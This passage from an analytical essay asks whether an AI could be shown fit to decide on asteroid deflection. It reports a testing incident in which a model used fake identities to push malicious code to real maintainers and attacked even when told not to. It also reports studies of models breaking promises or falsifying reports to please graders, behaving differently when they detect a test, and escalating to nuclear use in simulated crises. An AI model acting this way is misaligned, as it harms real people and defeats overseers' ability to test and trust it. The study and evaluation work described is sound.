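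This is a strong argument for writing the goal down, whether or not an AI ever uses it. The comparison with spaceflight is limited, though, because everyone in mission control wants the crew to survive, while countries in a risk corridor may want opposite things. They might all sign a vague agreement to "minimise harm" but refuse one that sets how many foreign deaths equal one domestic death.

Written rules also have gaps. SMPAG set aside its own planning threshold for 2024 YR4, with good reason, and none of the thresholds covered an impact on the Moon. Testing a written goal on imaginary asteroids should expose some of these gaps in advance, but only in the kinds of cases someone thinks to test.

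Finally, an AI may not do what its designers asked, even if its stated goal is clear. The cost calculation above does, because a short program follows its formula exactly, and anyone can check it. A general-purpose model learns its behaviour through training, so people who had approved its instructions would still need evidence that it follows them.

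## Can an AI be shown fit for a decision that cannot be rehearsed?

Testing alone can't show that an AI is fit for such a decision. Real asteroid threats are far too rare to supply enough trials, and tests on simulated threats are only as good as the simulator. General-purpose AI models are even harder to test because they may behave differently in situations they classify as tests. Other kinds of evidence can help, mostly for narrow jobs that engineers can specify exactly.

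### How many trials it takes

Suppose a system fails in a fraction p of cases. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any failure rate that would make such a clean record less than 5% likely. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a simple rule when n is large:

95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/n

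The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The rule is too rough for very small n, which needs the exact formula. After one success the bound is 95%, since a system that fails 95% of the time still has a 5% chance of succeeding on its only try. Without any other evidence, the hit on Dimorphos would show only that DART's failure rate was below 95%.

The table gives the number of trials for several targets. The costs assume that each trial is a practice deflection at $400 million, the National Science and Technology Council's lowest estimate for a mission.

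| Target: failure rate below | Trials needed, with no failures | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 5 | $2 billion |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | $12 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | $120 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | $1.2 trillion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | $12 trillion |

A single failure would raise the last requirement from about 30,000 trials to about 47,000. Real threats are too rare to supply that many trials. Asteroids of 50 metres hit Earth about once every 1,000 years, so 30,000 of them would take about 30 million years.

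Engineers faced this problem with aircraft software long before modern AI. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software that may fail at most once in a billion hours of flight. That is about 114,000 years, so nobody can demonstrate the rate by running the software and waiting.

A deflection decision doesn't need to be nearly that reliable, because it might come up once in a century. In the earlier invented example, launching now left a 2% chance of an impact and waiting left 8%. If an AI wrongly advised waiting one time in a hundred, the overall chance of an impact would rise from 2% to only 2.06%. Showing that its error rate is below 1 in 100 takes 299 clean trials, which is a manageable number of exercises. (Some errors would need a much lower rate, such as sending a harmless asteroid towards Earth.)

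The harder requirement is that the trials resemble the real decision in every way that affects the result. A practice deflection of a harmless asteroid tests the spacecraft, but not whether an AI would give good advice when a city is at risk, the asteroid's size is poorly known and two governments disagree.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argue in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that if someone starts with no opinion about a system and then watches it run for some time without failing, the chance that it will run for the same time again without failing is only about 50%. Similarly, after thirty flawless exercises, there is about a 50% chance that the next thirty will all be flawless. A one-shot decision depends only on the next case, which has about a 97% chance of success by the same reasoning. This fairly encouraging figure applies only if the next case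 comes from the same population as the first thirty.

### When the trials are simulated

Simulated trials are cheap, so their number is rarely the problem. The DART team simulated its final approach at least 10,000 times before launch. But simulated success counts only as far as the simulator is right:

chance of a real failure ≤ failure rate in the simulator + chance that the simulator is wrong in a way that matters

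More runs reduce only the first term. If specialists think there is a 5% chance that the simulator has an important error, a million perfect runs still leave a bound of about 5%. Reducing the second term requires comparing the simulator with reality. The DART team made many such comparisons for the spacecraft's steering, but the only full-scale comparison for the push from an impact is the strike itself.

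Simulated trials that share a wrong assumption are also not independent, however many are run. Nesvold's team, for example, assumed that a kinetic impactor would barely move a loose pile of rubble, and that assumption affected every simulated asteroid of that kind.

A majority vote among several AI systems could be more reliable than any one of them, but that reliability would still be hard to demonstrate. If three systems each give wrong advice one time in a hundred, and their errors are independent, at least two of them will be wrong together only about once in 3,400 cases. Butler and Finelli, who considered the same idea for aircraft software, objected that the calculation depends entirely on independence, and that demonstrating independence would take as much testing as demonstrating the final reliability directly. The objection is probably stronger for language models, since developers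 train them on much of the same text. Three models trained on the same papers would probably start from the same wrong value of beta.

### Behaviour in tests and behaviour in earnest

A conventional guidance program follows the same steps whether or not the asteroid is real. A general-purpose model can infer from clues whether the asteroid is real and behave differently as a result. If it does, even a large number of exercises won't reliably show how it would behave in a real emergency.

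In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set AI agents a hacking challenge in a simulated network. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, reports that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to its model Claude Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI found no real-world harm.

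AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. The challenge was nearly impossible, and nobody had told the agents to stay off the open internet or to avoid deceiving people.

To find out why it happened, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation and ran the model through it again (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). They also asked it which actions were within the scope of the task. Mythos 5 kept attacking under all 16 edits they made to the scenario. According to AISI (2026), telling the model that the target was a real and unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. When the researchers told it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Even if there had been no attacks in 25 runs, the upper bound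 on the rate would have been 11%.

Two of the findings bear on asteroid decisions. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked, it said that an attack would harm real people. Six of the seven models compared acted against their own stated judgement in this way. Governments therefore couldn't establish an AI's fitness by asking how it weighs foreign lives or whether a mission should be allowed to endanger a country that was safe. The AI might give excellent answers and then recommend something that contradicts them.

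Järviniemi and colleagues excluded another model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, because it was too aware of being in a simulation. That is a bad sign for this method of testing, since GPT-6 Astra was among the most capable models of the time. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5 but more often remarked that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the decline in attacks. The attack rates can't show which explanation is right, because both predict fewer attacks in tests.

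AISI found that two Claude models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it couldn't rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being evaluated.

The opposite mistake also happens. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which evaluators told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, although a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. Claude then broke into real systems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four cases. It later scanned roughly 481 million and found no others as serious. Four in 481 million is a far lower rate than the nine in 43 from AISI's challenge, but the two aren't comparable, because few of the 481 million transcripts gave the model any chance to reach a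 real system and AISI's challenge gave it every chance. Neither rate is much evidence of how an AI would handle an asteroid.

Extensive testing might even make the problem worse. An AI that has worked through 10,000 simulated asteroid threats and no real one would have good statistical grounds for thinking that the first real one is simulated too. During the 2024 YR4 alert, NASA told other agencies by email that this was not an exercise. A person who knew the sender could confirm that with a phone call, but an AI would have to decide whether to believe the email, since a test designer could have written the same thing.

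Agencies could make exercises harder to distinguish from real alerts by running them through the same channels and adding an imaginary asteroid to genuine telescope data. They could also train the AI to treat every case as possibly real. Both seem worth doing, but agencies would need yet another test to check whether they had worked.

### Models that aim to please the grader

Even a model that does not detect that it is being tested may have learned the wrong goal. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. A model could learn to do what its developers want or what the grader rewards, and its behaviour would look the same as long as the two agree.

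Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a task that required them to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although finishing the job meant breaking that promise.

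| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

Each figure comes from about 300 runs. The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the later version's honesty depended heavily on what it thought would earn a high score. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern. The researchers also measured harmless coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Deference to the grader on these choices clearly increased in two of the four main tests, and the other two gave mixed results.

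These were unfinished research versions of an older model, so the percentages don't describe the products people use. The mechanism is still a serious worry for planetary defense. Suppose specialists trained an AI on thousands of exercises and scored its recommendations. It might learn to judge asteroids well, or it might learn which recommendations those specialists like, and its scores would be excellent either way. If the specialists were wrong about the asteroid in a real emergency, an AI that had learned to please them would make the same mistake.

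Models can sometimes recognise tests for this tendency, as they can other tests. Højmark and colleagues show selected examples of models recognising the choice between pleasing users and pleasing graders as a trap. In one example, GPT-5.5 then wrote its code in the style that users preferred.

### Language models in simulated crises

No tests of AI on asteroid decisions have been published, so some of the most relevant evidence comes from studies in which language models made decisions in simulated international crises. Rivera and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had a language model play eight countries at once. All five models tested, now several generations old, tended to escalate conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

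In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, each playing the leader of a nuclear power. On every turn, the models assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

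At least one side made nuclear threats in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because a rule that simulated accidents escalated the lesser attack it had chosen.

The effect of deadlines is the most relevant result. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and won none of its matches against the other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won 75% of its matches. Testers who had seen only the open-ended games would have concluded that GPT-5.2 was cautious, perhaps too cautious.

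Payne notes that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Some of the aggression may also come from the roles, since the models played rival leaders, one of whom had a reputation for taking risks. The sample is small, and no people played the same games for comparison. Payne does cite Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were also very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation.

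An asteroid threat is much simpler than a nuclear crisis in one respect, because an asteroid has no strategy. It can't bluff or mistake a reconnaissance mission for an attack, so most of what Payne measured doesn't apply to deflecting it. The other governments are more like players in a crisis game. A country in the risk corridor might threaten to launch its own mission, and an AI adviser might respond to that as the models responded to each other. But every government would prefer the asteroid to miss Earth, whereas in Payne's games one side's gain was the other's loss.

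Both involve deadlines. A deflection has a last useful launch date, and as it approaches, the argument for acting on incomplete information gets stronger. A good adviser should respond to that, but only as much as the numbers justify. GPT-5.2's change of behaviour suggests that a deadline could push a model much further than that.

Asteroid decisions would be easier to test for this than nuclear ones, because they have a correct answer once someone has set the values. In the earlier example, launching now was the better choice if an impact would do more than $10.7 billion of damage. Testers could give a model that case hundreds of times and change only details that shouldn't matter, such as the names of the countries or how urgently the request is worded. If the model's threshold moved from $10.7 billion to $5 billion when the request sounded urgent, the testers would have found a measurable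 fault. A good result would still not be conclusive, because the model might have recognised that it was being tested.

### What other evidence can add

Engineers can test the parts of a system separately. If a decision has ten steps and each fails less than once in 1,000 cases, the whole chain fails less than once in 100, even if the failures are related. Testing this way takes more trials. To be 95% confident about all ten steps at once, engineers would need about 5,300 trials of each without a failure, compared with 299 of the complete system. But some steps can be tested on real cases. Astronomers calculate impact probabilities for real asteroids every day, while nobody can run the complete decision for real as a test. Testing the parts separately can still miss faults in how they fit together, such as the heater that upset DART's aim. It also doesn't make the hardest step, weighing everything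 and recommending a course of action, any easier to test.

A track record on lesser decisions would test judgement more directly. An AI could issue a private recommendation on every asteroid that reaches the risk list, and specialists could compare its advice with what later observations showed. This would take few resources and use real cases. But almost all of these asteroids turn out to be harmless, so a program that always recommended waiting would build up a nearly perfect record. Specialists would therefore have to judge whether each recommendation was sensible given what astronomers knew at the time, and the AI could again score well by giving the answers its graders prefer.

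Good conduct in small matters may not carry over to large ones either. AISI warns that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when it is confident of success, and that AISI's tests might not catch this. Developers replace their models every few months, while a deflection could take ten years from warning to strike. Agencies would have to either keep using an old model with a known record or switch to a better one with no record.

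Machine-checked proofs avoid the statistical limit because they cover every possible input, including rare dangerous ones. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) proved that the code of a small operating system core matches its specification, assuming that the compiler and the hardware work correctly. Engineers might similarly prove that a spacecraft's software can never arm a nuclear device without two valid codes, or that it will always steer away if it receives an abort command in time. These guarantees would hold even if an unreliable AI were giving the software its instructions.

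But a proof covers only what someone has stated precisely, and a condition like "substantially more likely" is not yet precise enough. A proof about a deflection would also have to assume values for the asteroid's mass and beta. Stating the condition precisely is even harder for a general-purpose model, because nobody knows how to express "gives good advice" as a mathematical property of its billions of internal numbers.

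Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is doing by examining those numbers directly. It could address the problem of test awareness, since a model's internal activity might show that it recognises a test even when it never says so. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic results showing that this is partly possible. In about 5% of a sample of Claude Opus 4.8's training episodes, a monitor found internal signs that the model was aware of a grader, even though neither the task nor the model mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader in a later model, Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed.

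A similar monitor could check whether an AI adviser believed an asteroid was imaginary. If the monitor detected that belief, people would know to distrust the advice. If it found nothing, they would learn less, because it may miss a belief that the model represents in an unfamiliar way. To measure how often that happens, researchers need cases where they already know what the model believes, and they have none from a real asteroid emergency.

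### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Regulators in fields such as nuclear power have long relied on safety cases. A safety case can combine tests, proofs, monitoring and physical safeguards, so no single one has to be conclusive. It also makes the assumptions visible, so outsiders can challenge them one at a time.

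The closest thing to a safety case for an advanced AI is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). Its section on misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that conflicts with what people intended, rests on eight claims. These include that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and that severe, unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Other claims address what would happen if the models were misaligned anyway, and treat reversible and irreversible harms separately. The report lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes.

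This layered structure reduces risk because harm requires every layer to fail. If there is a 5% chance that the model is misaligned and a 20% chance that the safeguards would fail to contain it, the risk is 1%. By contrast, an argument that needs eight independent claims to be true, each 95% likely, has only a 66% chance of holding. The 1% figure assumes that a misaligned model can't weaken the safeguards, which is hard to guarantee if the model is capable.

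Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They described their review as "relatively lightweight". It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions.

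Outside reviewers do find problems. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its claim about the risks of AI automating AI research, and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, used much more private data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

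An argument that an AI is safe because it isn't very capable would be little use in planetary defense. An AI that could plan a deflection, weigh the risks and persuade governments to act would be too capable for that argument to apply. Its safety case would have to show that it uses its abilities as intended.

An AI's fitness would be far easier to show for some uses than others. To rely on an AI's impact probability, people only need to know that the number is right, which another centre can check. Before relying on its decision to launch, they would also need to know that it will behave in a real emergency as it did in exercises. The main reason to expect this of a guidance program like SMART Nav is that the same code runs in both. Nobody yet has evidence that would justify much confidence that a general-purpose model will do the same.

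## How well would governments make the decision themselves?

Governments would probably get the science right, but they might not agree on a mission or fund one in time. Any case for giving the decision to an AI has to start with those possible failures, because governments are the alternative. Governments have never made this decision for real, so the evidence comes from the law, from exercises and from the brief alarm over the asteroid 2024 YR4, which ended before anyone had to commit to a mission.

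### Who could order a mission

No person or organisation has the job of deciding. IAWN and SMPAG only advise. SMPAG normally meets twice a year, for a few days at a time, and its recommendations are not binding (Johnson, 2025, *Security, policy, and legal challenges of planetary defense*). It also works by consensus, so a single member could stop it from sending recommendations to governments, as Byers, Boley and Hook (2023) warn in *Planetary Defence Decision Tree*. The other space agencies could carry on informally without that member, with little loss of legal authority because SMPAG has none.

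The UN Security Council has the most power to take charge. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can declare something a threat to international peace and issue orders that bind all 193 member countries. *Planetary Defence* (Byers and Boley, 2023) argues that an asteroid would surely qualify, since the Council used this power to send 680 extra police to Haiti after the 2010 earthquake. The Council could authorise a mission that would otherwise be illegal and excuse the countries carrying it out from paying for any damage. It can also act fast. It passed a resolution the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and 16 days later it ordered every country to outlaw the financing of terrorists.

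But a resolution needs nine of the Council's 15 votes, and China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each veto it. If one of them did, the UN General Assembly could vote by majority to support a mission, but its resolutions aren't binding and can't make an illegal mission legal. Byers and Boley see some benefit in the veto because it could stop a rash deflection. They have a point, since a premature launch can be worse than waiting. But a veto can stop a good mission just as easily, and a country outside the risk corridor might have little to lose by using one.

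A country could also go ahead alone. Byers and Boley find no rule of international law that directly forbids this if the mission isn't nuclear, though the country would have to consult others first. If the mission put other countries at risk, they might protest or impose sanctions. Byers and colleagues also raise the possibility of a missile strike on the launch site. Within a government, the armed forces might take over from the civilian space agency. They usually have more money and influence than the agency, but less expertise and no seat in SMPAG.

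Lawyers disagree about whether a country that could deflect an asteroid must do so to save another country. SMPAG's legal experts found no such duty. Byers and Boley think the experts were wrong, because treaties on the sea, aviation and space all require the rescue of people in distress, which suggests a general principle of law. Even on Byers and Boley's view, no country would have to develop the ability to deflect asteroids in order to help others.

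### Who pays if a deflection fails

Under the Liability Convention of 1972, a country whose spacecraft damages another country's spacecraft in space pays only if it was at fault. If a spacecraft causes damage on the ground, the countries that launched it pay even if they did nothing wrong. Diplomats wrote the rule for ground damage with falling rockets and satellites in mind. SMPAG's legal experts think it would ordinarily also cover damage from an asteroid whose impact point a mission had moved from one country to another. Kendal and colleagues are less sure, because the convention leaves open how directly the spacecraft must cause the damage.

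Byers and Boley can imagine a country paying for another Chelyabinsk, but they note that an asteroid big enough to justify a deflection could do more damage than any country could afford. Johnson doubts that anyone would apply the rule so rigidly and argues that a country that acts without negligence or malice shouldn't have to pay. Byers and Boley see the rule as a strong incentive to be careful, and it probably is, but a government that fears an unlimited bill may also turn down a good mission.

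Kendal and colleagues suggest that if many countries adopted a detailed plan together, they could all count as having launched the mission and share the cost of a failure. They concede that current legal practice probably doesn't support this reading.

The countries that launch the spacecraft are liable for a failure however they reached the decision, even if they left it to an AI. Their governments therefore have a good reason to keep the power to cancel the mission.

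### What happened in the exercises

In April 2024, NASA and the Federal Emergency Management Agency held their fifth planetary defense exercise for US agencies, and included international partners for the first time. About 95 people attended over two days. NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 5 After-Action Report* (2024) describes the problem they faced. The imaginary asteroid, the same one described earlier, had a 72% chance of hitting Earth on 12 July 2038 and was 60 to 800 metres across. Telescopes would not be able to see it again for seven months. An impact might affect anywhere from zero to 20 million people, with an average of about 270,000. Deflecting the asteroid might take anywhere from one to twelve kinetic impactors.

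The participants put three options to senior officials:

- wait for new telescope observations in November 2024;
- start building a flyby spacecraft, at a cost of $200 million to $400 million;
- start building a spacecraft that would stay alongside the asteroid, for $800 million to $1 billion, with the option of adding a means of deflection for another $200 million to $300 million.

NASA's *Quick-Look Briefing* (2024) reports that the senior officials favoured building spacecraft but predicted that Congress would be unlikely to pay for a reconnaissance mission until an impact was 100% certain. "Congress will tell us to wait," one participant wrote. This was only a forecast, and NASA's list of key participants includes nobody from Congress. Still, the officials knew what they wanted to do, and they already had good advice, including an American benchmark for considering reconnaissance once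 the probability of impact reaches 1%.

The exercise also exposed gaps in the procedure. Existing thresholds indicate when to start considering missions, but not how to choose between them. Some participants thought SMPAG would make the choice. Nobody had settled how much risk was acceptable. A participant from US Space Command suggested deciding that first and then choosing missions to match, but someone from NASA replied that planetary defense had never worked that way. Officials also lacked a schedule showing the latest date they could approve each mission. NASA recommended work on all of these gaps.

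Later that year, SMPAG held an exercise of its own and handled the technical work well. An imaginary asteroid called 2024 PDC25 had a 1.6% chance of hitting Earth on 24 April 2041, and by early October 2024 the probability had risen to 10%. The agencies met every week and divided up the work on missions, spacecraft, costs, communication and law. After ten weeks they agreed on five recommendations, which Cano, Barbee and colleagues (2025), in *Overall Results of the SMPAG Work Package on Mission Scenarios*, set out:

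1. Start designing a flyby mission.
2. Consider redirecting spacecraft that are already in flight.
3. Start designing a reconnaissance spacecraft to stay alongside the asteroid.
4. Start designing kinetic impactors and an ion beam mission.
5. Simulate whether an impact could break the asteroid up.

This was a sensible way to handle a 10% threat. Design costs much less than construction, so agencies could begin early and stop if the asteroid turned out to be harmless.

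The second stage jumped ahead to April 2028. A flyby had shown that the asteroid was about 150 metres across, and the possible impact points now lay along a 470 km strip of Angola and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The teams compared two directions for pushing the asteroid.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Shift needed to miss Earth | 7,370 km | 15,352 km |
| What lies along the way | Densely populated parts of Africa and Europe | Fewer people and large areas of ocean |
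| Kinetic impactors needed | Not possible | 4 to 7, plus a spacecraft to observe |
| Ion beam spacecraft needed | 2 or 3 | 4 or 5 |
| Nuclear missions needed | 1, carrying several devices | 1, carrying several devices |

A cheaper option was to use two ion beam spacecraft to push the asteroid only part of the way south, so that it still hit Earth but far from most people. Cano and colleagues considered this reasonable if the impact would not do too much harm to the Antarctic ice sheets or cause dangerous tsunamis.

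The agencies left three choices to governments: north or south, a full or partial deflection, and which method to use. The exercise ended before the political argument over these choices would have started. It also left open whether governments would pay to build a spacecraft before they were sure of an impact. In the scenario, they paid only for the flyby spacecraft's design until the impact became certain in August 2025, and construction started after that.

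Agreement was probably easier without China and Russia. Their space agencies belong to SMPAG, but neither is among the eleven agencies and institutions, besides observers, that the record of *Meeting #23 (Oct 2024)* (2024) lists as represented. Byers and colleagues had complained in 2023 that most earlier exercises left both countries out of the missions without explaining whether anyone had invited them.

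The decision-makers did deadlock in the 2019 exercise in which space agencies saved Denver but a fragment of the asteroid destroyed New York. Byers and Boley report that the decision-makers could have sent a nuclear device as a backup but failed to agree on it in time. The disagreement was part of a fictional story, so it shows what can happen if governments deadlock, but not that real governments would.

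### The case for handing the decision to an AI

These weaknesses suggest an argument for delegation:

1. Governments would be too slow, biased, divided and short-sighted to decide well.
2. An AI would be less so.
3. Whoever would decide better should decide.

If all three premises are true, an AI should decide. People who make this argument may not state the third one, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

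Slow deliberation usually adds little to the total delay, because spacecraft take years to build. In the 2024 PDC25 exercise, the agencies assumed at least three years for a flyby mission and about five for one that stays alongside the asteroid. If an AI had written SMPAG's recommendations in an afternoon instead of ten weeks, a deflector due to strike ten years before the predicted impact might have struck ten weeks earlier, which would reduce the necessary push by only about 2%. Building the spacecraft a year faster would help about five times as much. A fast decision might matter more if astronomers found the asteroid only months before impact and a deflector was ready to launch. People on Earth can't react fast enough to steer a spacecraft in the last hours of its approach, but DART's software already handled that part.

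**Bias.** Johnson expects officials to want to wait for better data, but also to want to do something bold to satisfy voters and feel in control. Drawing on the early response to COVID-19, Johnson advises leaning towards action, since it is better to deal with an overreaction than to do too little. That is good advice for reconnaissance and evacuation planning, but bad advice for deflection, which could turn a likely miss into a hit.

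Byers and colleagues raise a harder case, in which deflecting the asteroid would be riskier than letting it hit. The best plan might then be to evacuate a city and accept its loss. An elected government would find that extremely hard to choose, even if estimates clearly showed it was safer. An adviser that doesn't need votes could be valuable here.

It is much less clear that an AI would be free of its own biases. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, GPT-5.2 was far more aggressive in games with a deadline, and deflecting an asteroid also involves deadlines. No one appears to have published a comparison of officials and an AI on the same asteroid case. The evidence about officials is also weak, because NASA designed the April 2024 exercise to be a "low-stress, no-fault" event and everyone in the room knew the asteroid was imaginary. Tests of AI have some of the same problems. A direct comparison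 would still be worth making, and it would be easy to add to the next exercise.

Some apparent bias is also deliberate. Officials wrote the American benchmarks to count only American losses, and an AI that followed them would also leave out losses elsewhere.

Suppose an AI studied the asteroid heading for Angola and recommended the longer southern route. A country exposed to tsunamis from a failed attempt might object, even if it found no mistake in the calculation, because someone else had put its people in danger without asking. Byers and colleagues write that sovereign states "are not required to make sacrifices to achieve global utilitarian outcomes".

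The third premise fails here because political deadlock is mostly a problem of legitimacy, meaning whether the people affected have reason to accept a decision that goes against them. Better calculation doesn't give them that reason, just as a surgeon who knows better than the patient which operation is best still needs the patient's consent. A decision by an AI alone would give none of the UN's 193 member countries a vote. Even a binding Security Council resolution would leave 178 of them without one, and Byers and colleagues expect that this could cause a widespread backlash if the mission moved the impact to another country.

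AI wouldn't necessarily end the disagreement between governments. If each government had its own AI, with instructions to protect its own people, the AIs would probably reach conflicting decisions, just as the governments do. If governments shared one AI, they would have to agree on who should build it and whose losses it should count, and they haven't agreed on whose losses should count even without an AI.

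Supporters of delegation can reasonably reply that deadlock is unfair too. If governments argue until the last launch date has passed, the asteroid will hit people who never consented to that. Governments could avoid this by turning the advance agreement that Schweickart proposed into a treaty and appointing an AI to apply it. The treaty would give the AI's decisions some legitimacy, but it could do the same for a committee of people. Byers and Boley suggest an agreement of this kind, under which any deflection would have to follow the science, use the safest technology available in time, and be led by several countries' civilian space agencies. The difficulty is getting countries to sign such an agreement.

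**Short-sightedness** is probably the most serious fault. Between the April 2024 exercise and the imaginary impact, the United States would hold four presidential elections and seven elections to Congress. Participants worried about budget cycles, new leaders, and a public that would grow tired of warnings. An AI doesn't have to win elections, but to overcome the problem it would need control of a large budget for more than a decade, which no legislature seems likely to grant. Congress could provide the same stability without an AI by setting aside a fund in advance.

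An AI might not even provide continuity, since its developers would probably replace it many times in 14 years.

### Where an AI would help

The case for using AI is much stronger for the work that leads up to a decision. Over 14 years, the observations, the available rockets and the people in charge would all change. An AI could recalculate the options after each new observation and warn officials which option would expire next.

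In the April 2024 exercise, for example, one possible launch date for the flyby was September 2027. Officials who waited for the November 2024 observations before starting would have had 34 months to build the spacecraft, slightly less than the usual three years. Waiting another year would have left only 22 months. An AI could show those figures to every new minister or member of Congress, though specialists would have to check them.

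An AI system could also keep track of spacecraft that might be redirected to look at the asteroid. Senior officials were very interested in this during the exercise, and a participant from ESA proposed sending Gaia, a space telescope that was mapping the stars. But there was no established process for finding suitable spacecraft. Searching hundreds of designs and orbits is tedious work that software can do well, and engineers can check each suggestion.

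An AI could also show officials when their choices are inconsistent. Suppose Congress would pay $400 million for a flyby if an impact were certain, but not if the probability were 72%. Suppose also that the flyby is useful only if the asteroid is going to hit, and call its value in that case V. Paying when the impact is certain makes sense only if V is at least $400 million. Refusing at 72% makes sense only if 0.72 × V is less than $400 million, so V must be below about $556 million. It would be a strange coincidence if V fell in that narrow range, especially for an asteroid that could devastate a region. Congress could reply that it is only waiting for the telescopes. That would be reasonable until November 2024, because little would be lost by waiting until then, but it would become harder to justify with each launch date that passes.

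The same method could test whether officials treat countries equally. In a 2023 exercise scenario, the shorter route for pushing the asteroid's impact point off Earth crossed south-eastern Africa. The other route was more than twice as long and crossed the Atlantic, the southern United States and Mexico. An AI could give officials that case, then a version in which the shorter route crosses the United States and the longer one crosses Africa. Anyone who chose the shorter route the first time and the longer one the second would have to explain the difference to the other governments taking part.

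## Would a human veto make an AI's decision safe?

A human veto would make an AI's decision safer only if the people holding it could recognise a bad recommendation and had a safe alternative when they refused it. A veto, which is level 3 of the four delegation levels, looks like a natural compromise because the AI does the analysis while governments keep the final say.

### What a veto needs

People can stop a bad decision by an AI if they have time to examine it, information that doesn't come from the AI, the competence to judge the decision, the authority to refuse it, and a safe default if they do refuse.

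Time is usually ample, since a few weeks of checking add little to the years it takes to build a deflector.

Independent information is harder to get. Three centres calculate impact probabilities separately, so a wrong figure from an AI would stand out. But to check a recommendation to launch, someone would have to redo the analysis behind it, and after ten years of leaving that work to an AI, few people might still be able to. Hawley (2017), who worked on the US Army's Patriot air defense system for more than 35 years, describes this problem in *Patriot Wars*. Operators who only monitor a machine get less practice, notice trouble later and take longer to step in.

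A minister with the power to stop a mission probably couldn't find a mistake in its plan, and an engineer who could find it may have no power to stop the mission. It is also unclear which countries would have a veto. If every country in the risk corridor had one, any of them could block a mission that would save the others, but if only the launching country had one, the others would have no protection.

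The biggest problem with a human veto is that blocking a launch can also be dangerous. A factory robot stands still when someone presses its stop button, but an asteroid keeps coming after a veto. An early veto may do little harm because there will be another launch date, but vetoing the last possible launch is as irreversible as launching.

### How often people catch a machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports a founding experiment that compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. According to Skitka's more detailed report, *Automation*, 80 students each had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. For half of the students, an aid announced the events and gave instructions, but it missed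 six events and gave wrong instructions for six others. The researchers had warned these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always accurate.

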